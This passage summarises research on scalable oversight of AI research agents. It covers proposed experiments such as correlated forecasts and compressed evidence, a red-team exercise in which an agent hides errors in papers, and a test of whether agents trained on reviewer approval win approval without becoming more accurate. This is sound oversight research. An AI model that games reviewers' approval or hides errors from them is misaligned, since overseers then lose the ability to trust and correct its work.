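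Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of the year. He suggests that agents could compensate for weak judgment by trying many ideas and repeatedly replicating the most interesting results. Replication would filter out many flukes, but not results that depend on a false assumption shared by all the replications.

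Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that don't require solving alignment first:

- **Borrowed expertise.** Give non-experts a question that experts can answer reliably, then measure how much each oversight method improves their answers. The questions should include some with evidence that overlaps in complicated ways.
- **Correlated forecasts.** Ask agents to predict groups of related events. If ten results each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 35% if they are independent, but 90% if they all depend on one assumption. An agent that ignores the connection will score badly once the outcomes are known.
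- **Compressed evidence.** Have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and score them by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to check. However, if the original studies share a false assumption, the new ones could earn a high score by preserving it.
- **Hidden errors.** Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help.

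The last experiment comes closest to testing Bowkis and colleagues' main claim because it would show which errors survive review, but its results would depend on how well the first team imitates the errors that training produces. A more direct test would train agents on reviewers' approval, using questions whose answers are known but hidden from the reviewers. If the papers' approval ratings rose while their conclusions became no more accurate, the trainer would have measured the problem on a task where it could do no harm.
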